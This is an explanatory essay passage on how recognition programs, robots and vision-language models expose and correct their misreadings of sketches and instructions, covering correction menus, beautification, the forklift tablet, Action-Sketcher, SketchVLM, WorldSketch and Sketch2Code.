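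Redrawing needs no menu, and it is the only remedy when the program fails to interpret a stroke as anything. But the program may make the same mistake again. With speech, repetition makes recognition worse, because people speak more carefully when they repeat themselves, and careful speech is less like the normal speech the software is designed to recognize. Switching to a keyboard avoids this, but keyboards are often slow or unavailable where people draw or dictate.

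The user may also have to undo what the program did after misreading the drawing. In Burlap a stray stroke does no harm, but if a program reads the mark for "save" as "delete", redrawing the mark won't restore what was deleted.

A list of possible readings interrupts the user, and it works only if it includes the right reading and the user can recognise it. "Checkbox" and "radio button" are easy to tell apart, but Burlap's menu for whether three radio buttons belong together offers "separate", "sequence:2" and "sequence:3", which most people would need explained to them. If the right reading is missing, Mankoff suggests letting the user edit one of the others, for example by dragging the end of a line.

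Much of the evidence on which correction method is faster comes from speech. Mankoff (1999) cites a finding by Suhm that repeating a word aloud took less time than picking it from a list, but that repairing only the wrong part of the word was better than both. The equivalent for a drawing would be to redraw an arrow's head and leave its shaft alone.

Whether a program should ask at all depends on how often its best guess is right. Mankoff wrote each letter of the alphabet 25 times on a PalmPilot, a pocket computer with a pen. The device always recognised "e", but it also read 8% of the "k"s and 3% of the "l"s as "e". If all letters were equally common, an "e" on the screen would be correct with probability

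$$\frac{1}{1+0.08+0.03} \approx 90\%.$$

Suppose one guess in ten is wrong, answering a menu takes two seconds, and correcting a wrong letter later takes ten. Corrections then take an average of one second per letter, so the program should guess. If each correction took a minute, the average would be six seconds and the program should ask. In practice, the burden of answering or correcting varies with what the user is doing, and Mankoff describes work by Horvitz that takes into account the user's task and willingness to be interrupted.

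### Postponing the decision

A program can also keep several readings of a drawing until it has more evidence. If someone sketches a box and then writes a word beside it, the two could be a button and a separate label, or together a checkbox. A program that settled on "button" after the first stroke would have discarded the checkbox reading. Mankoff's software therefore stores the competing readings and can show the user how it is interpreting a drawing before it commits to one.

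The longer a program waits, the more the user may have drawn on top of a mistake. A program that waits also has to keep the original input. Larson and Mowatt (2003), in *Speech Error Correction*, describe speech systems whose correction windows were designed on the assumption that people would open them before trying anything else. People who opened them last found an empty list of alternatives, because the software had already discarded the data.

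### Tidying the strokes

*Interactive Beautification* (Igarashi, Matsuoka and colleagues, 1997) presented Pegasus, a drawing program that shows how it has interpreted a user's rough line by replacing it with a neat one. The neat line satisfies some geometric relation to the rest of the drawing. HCI Museum's *Interactive Beautification* lists seven such relations: connection, parallelism, perpendicularity, alignment, congruence, symmetry and equal intervals.

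If several neat lines would fit, Pegasus displays them all in place, along with the relations each is based on. The user clicks on the right line, or accepts the default by drawing the next stroke. This makes correction quick, and *Error Correction Techniques* points out that choosing another line also signals that the program's first guess was wrong. But a user who keeps drawing without looking also accepts the default, so the program can't distinguish approval from inattention.

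Tidying can also impose a relation the person never meant. Suppose someone draws a road narrowing into the distance, with its two edges 2 degrees from parallel. The gap between them shrinks by about 3.5 millimetres over 10 centimetres. A program that makes the edges exactly parallel removes the narrowing, which was the point of the drawing, and the result looks more deliberate than the rough version. Sketchpad avoided this by making the user specify which lines were parallel, but this added a step for every pair.

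Xu, Yan and colleagues, in *Global Beautification of 2D and 3D Layouts with Interactive Ambiguity Resolution*, also found that automatic tidying often produces results people don't want. Their program previews the tidy layout without changing the original, and displays the relations it has inferred so the user can edit them. Displaying the relations is safer than showing only the tidy layout, because two boxes can line up on the screen whether or not the program has recorded that they must.

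### Reading a mark from what surrounds it

Other systems reduce misreading by using information from outside the drawing. For the robotic forklift described earlier, in Correa, Walter and colleagues' *Multimodal Interaction with an Autonomous Forklift* (2010), a circle is an order to pick up a pallet or to put one down, depending on what it encloses. A circle that encloses no pallet and is too large to mark a drop-off point is a path to drive along, but the working system included only the pallet commands.

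The forklift may be wrong about its surroundings. In one published screenshot, it detects a pallet where there is none. If a user circled that spot to set down a load, the same rule could make the forklift read the circle as an order to pick something up.

The tablet outlines objects that the forklift has identified as pallets in blue and other objects in red, so a user can spot an object mistaken for a pallet before drawing anything. Correa and colleagues also planned to let users cross out an object to indicate that it wasn't a pallet.

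Users of this system could say "Come to receiving" to summon the forklift, but their speech did not affect how the system interpreted their marks. Words can also help determine what marks mean, as the short phrases in AnyUser do. QuickSet, a map program that Mankoff describes, combined the user's speech and drawing, then let the user choose among the remaining interpretations.

Correa and colleagues tested the forklift's tablet with 12 engineering students. When a pickup command failed, the tablet gave no message and the task disappeared from the list. Ten of the students could still tell it had failed, though several asked for an explicit warning. The forklift was in plain view throughout, so the result is weak evidence that a supervisor with only the tablet would notice a failure.

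### When the machine draws its plan

A robot can also show how it has interpreted an instruction before it moves. Action-Sketcher, which Tan and colleagues presented in January 2026, divides a written instruction into small steps. For each step, it marks the camera image with boxes for the objects involved, points for places to touch or aim at, and arrows for movements. To pour tea, it might mark the handle of the pot, then draw an arrow from the spout to the cup. Because the robot makes these drawings from written instructions, they show how it has understood the words and the scene, but not how it would understand a person's sketch.

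The drawing also guides the robot's movements, so it is worth correcting. Without it, the robot completed 15% of the steps in tidying a table, compared with 52% for the full system. Wrong drawings caused 61% of failures. Tan and colleagues therefore let a supervisor pause the robot and make small changes to the drawing before each movement.

| Task | Steps completed alone | Steps completed with corrections |
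|---|---|---|
| Tidying a table | 52.0% | 75.0% |
| Pouring tea | 27.6% | 44.0% |
| Picking up and placing objects | 67.0% | 85.5% |

These gains are useful, though the paper's description of the corrected results as close to perfect doesn't fit the tea task. The trials were few, with 10 attempts at each of the first two tasks and 30 at the third. The experiment also measured how many steps the robot completed, but not how many wrong drawings the supervisor noticed or missed. A supervisor who knows the experiment is about correcting drawings will probably check them more carefully than someone who just wants the table tidied.

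Correction also takes time. People using Tan and colleagues' tool to mark up training images completed 2.3 steps a minute. At that rate, drawing all 16 steps of tidying the table would take about seven minutes, although checking drawings that are mostly right should be faster. The team also trained the robot on slightly displaced boxes and points so that it would tolerate small errors, which means it may respond weakly to a small correction.

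### When the machine draws its explanation

*SketchVLM* (Collins, Bolton and colleagues, April 2026) prompts an existing vision-language model to explain its answers by drawing on a separate layer over the user's image. The model puts a numbered marker on each object when asked how many a picture contains, and draws a falling ball's path when asked which bucket it will land in.

To measure whether the drawings matched the answers, the researchers gave only the drawings to another model and had it infer the answers. On three kinds of puzzle, it inferred the original answer from 95.5% of GPT-5's drawings and 94.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's. But a drawing can match a wrong answer. In one set of ball puzzles, GPT-5's drawing matched its answer 99% of the time, but it chose the right container only 68.5% of the time. So in about 30% of those puzzles, the user would have seen a wrong answer and a drawing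 that supported it.

Whether a person could catch such an error depends on what the drawing makes visible. A path through the wall of a maze is obviously wrong, and so is a numbered marker on an empty patch of floor. A plausible curve into the wrong bucket is much harder to reject, because the viewer has to predict the ball's path to know it is wrong.

Markers can also show that a correct answer rests on poor evidence. GPT-5 gave the right count in 75.4% of the counting tasks but scored only 51.0% for putting its markers on the right objects. A user who saw misplaced markers would have reason to distrust the count, even if it was right.

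Collins and colleagues write that the drawings let users verify a model's reasoning at a glance. In the main evaluation, people rated the quality of the drawings, giving Gemini's an average of 4.14 out of 5 and GPT-5's 3.70, but nobody measured whether people caught more wrong answers with the drawings than without them. The researchers warn that users may trust incorrect drawings too much. A fair test would show people a mix of right and wrong answers, some with drawings and some without, and count the wrong answers they accepted.

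### Learning from a failed attempt

A robot can also find its mistakes by acting and seeing what happens. In November, *WorldSketch* (Wang, 2026) presented a system that does this in simulated kitchens. A vision-language model uses a written instruction and camera images to build a "sketch", a small internal model of the scene. To open a cabinet, the sketch needs only the door, its handle, its hinge and the angle the door should reach. Everything else in the kitchen is only an obstacle to avoid.

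Before the robot moves, the system draws this model over the camera images so that the vision-language model can check it. In a replay of recorded runs, skipping the check reduced the share of correct first models from 80% to 58%. Images can't resolve every ambiguity, however. For example, a tap may turn on by tilting its lever or by lifting it, so the system keeps several hypotheses and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each attempt.

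Suppose the robot gives "tilt left" a probability of 60%, "tilt right" 25% and "lift" 15%. It tilts the lever left and the lever resists. If the probability of resistance is 10% when "tilt left" is correct, 80% when "tilt right" is correct and 50% when "lift" is correct, the probabilities become about 18%, 60% and 22%, and the robot tries tilting right. If no hypothesis remains plausible, the vision-language model revises its model of the scene. After a complete failure, it starts again from a summary of what went wrong.

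With OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the robot succeeded in 82 of 90 attempts at kitchen tasks. Its first model of the scene contained at least one error in 22 of those attempts, 17 of which still succeeded. In another test, starting afresh raised the number of successes from 63 to 72 out of 90. All of this took place in simulation, and Wang found that the system could handle depth measurement errors of half a centimetre but not of one centimetre.

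### Why a wrong goal can succeed

Acting exposes a mistake only if the mistake makes the outcome differ from the robot's prediction. For example, if a person wants the front left burner of a stove lit, WorldSketch chooses a knob and records which burner should light.

| The robot's mistake | What happens | Does the robot notice? |
|---|---|---|
| It turns the right knob the wrong way | The knob resists | Yes |
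| It turns the rear left knob but watches the front left burner | The burner it watches stays dark | Yes |
| It thinks the person meant the rear left burner | The rear left burner lights, as expected | No |

In the last case the robot's model of the stove is accurate. The check compares the result with the robot's own idea of the goal, so it can't show that the idea is wrong. It also wouldn't catch the error of the robot that misread a drawn fork and laid a spoon beside every plate, because every spoon would be where the robot planned to put it.

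Wang's tests in simulated buildings include cases of this kind. In one set of 100 routes, a robot following written directions failed 25 times. In 14 of those failures, it ended at the wrong room, door or landmark, such as a second fire extinguisher further down the corridor. The robot had still found a fire extinguisher, and it met no obstacle that would have revealed the mistake.

Checking results still removes many errors. In the kitchens, only two of the robot's 81 claims of success were wrong. But the tasks had clear instructions, such as opening a particular door, which are harder to misread than a vague request or a rough drawing.

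### Waiting for comments or asking questions

A web page with the wrong layout usually loads as well as the right one, so software that turns drawings into web pages can learn even less from failure and has to get corrections from the user. Ryan Li, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang compared two ways of getting them in *Sketch2Code* (2024), a test in which ten vision-language models turned rough sketches into web pages. In one, a simulated user commented on each attempt and the model revised the page. In the other, the model asked the user questions.

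Professional designers in a separate study significantly preferred a system that asked questions, but even the best models struggled to find questions that led to steady improvement. The preference makes sense because, as with FlashProg, users can answer a question without first noticing a mistake. But a model can only ask about a choice it has identified. If it takes the shop owner's larger box for a text field and never considers a photograph, it may ask what colour the field should be instead of what the box represents.
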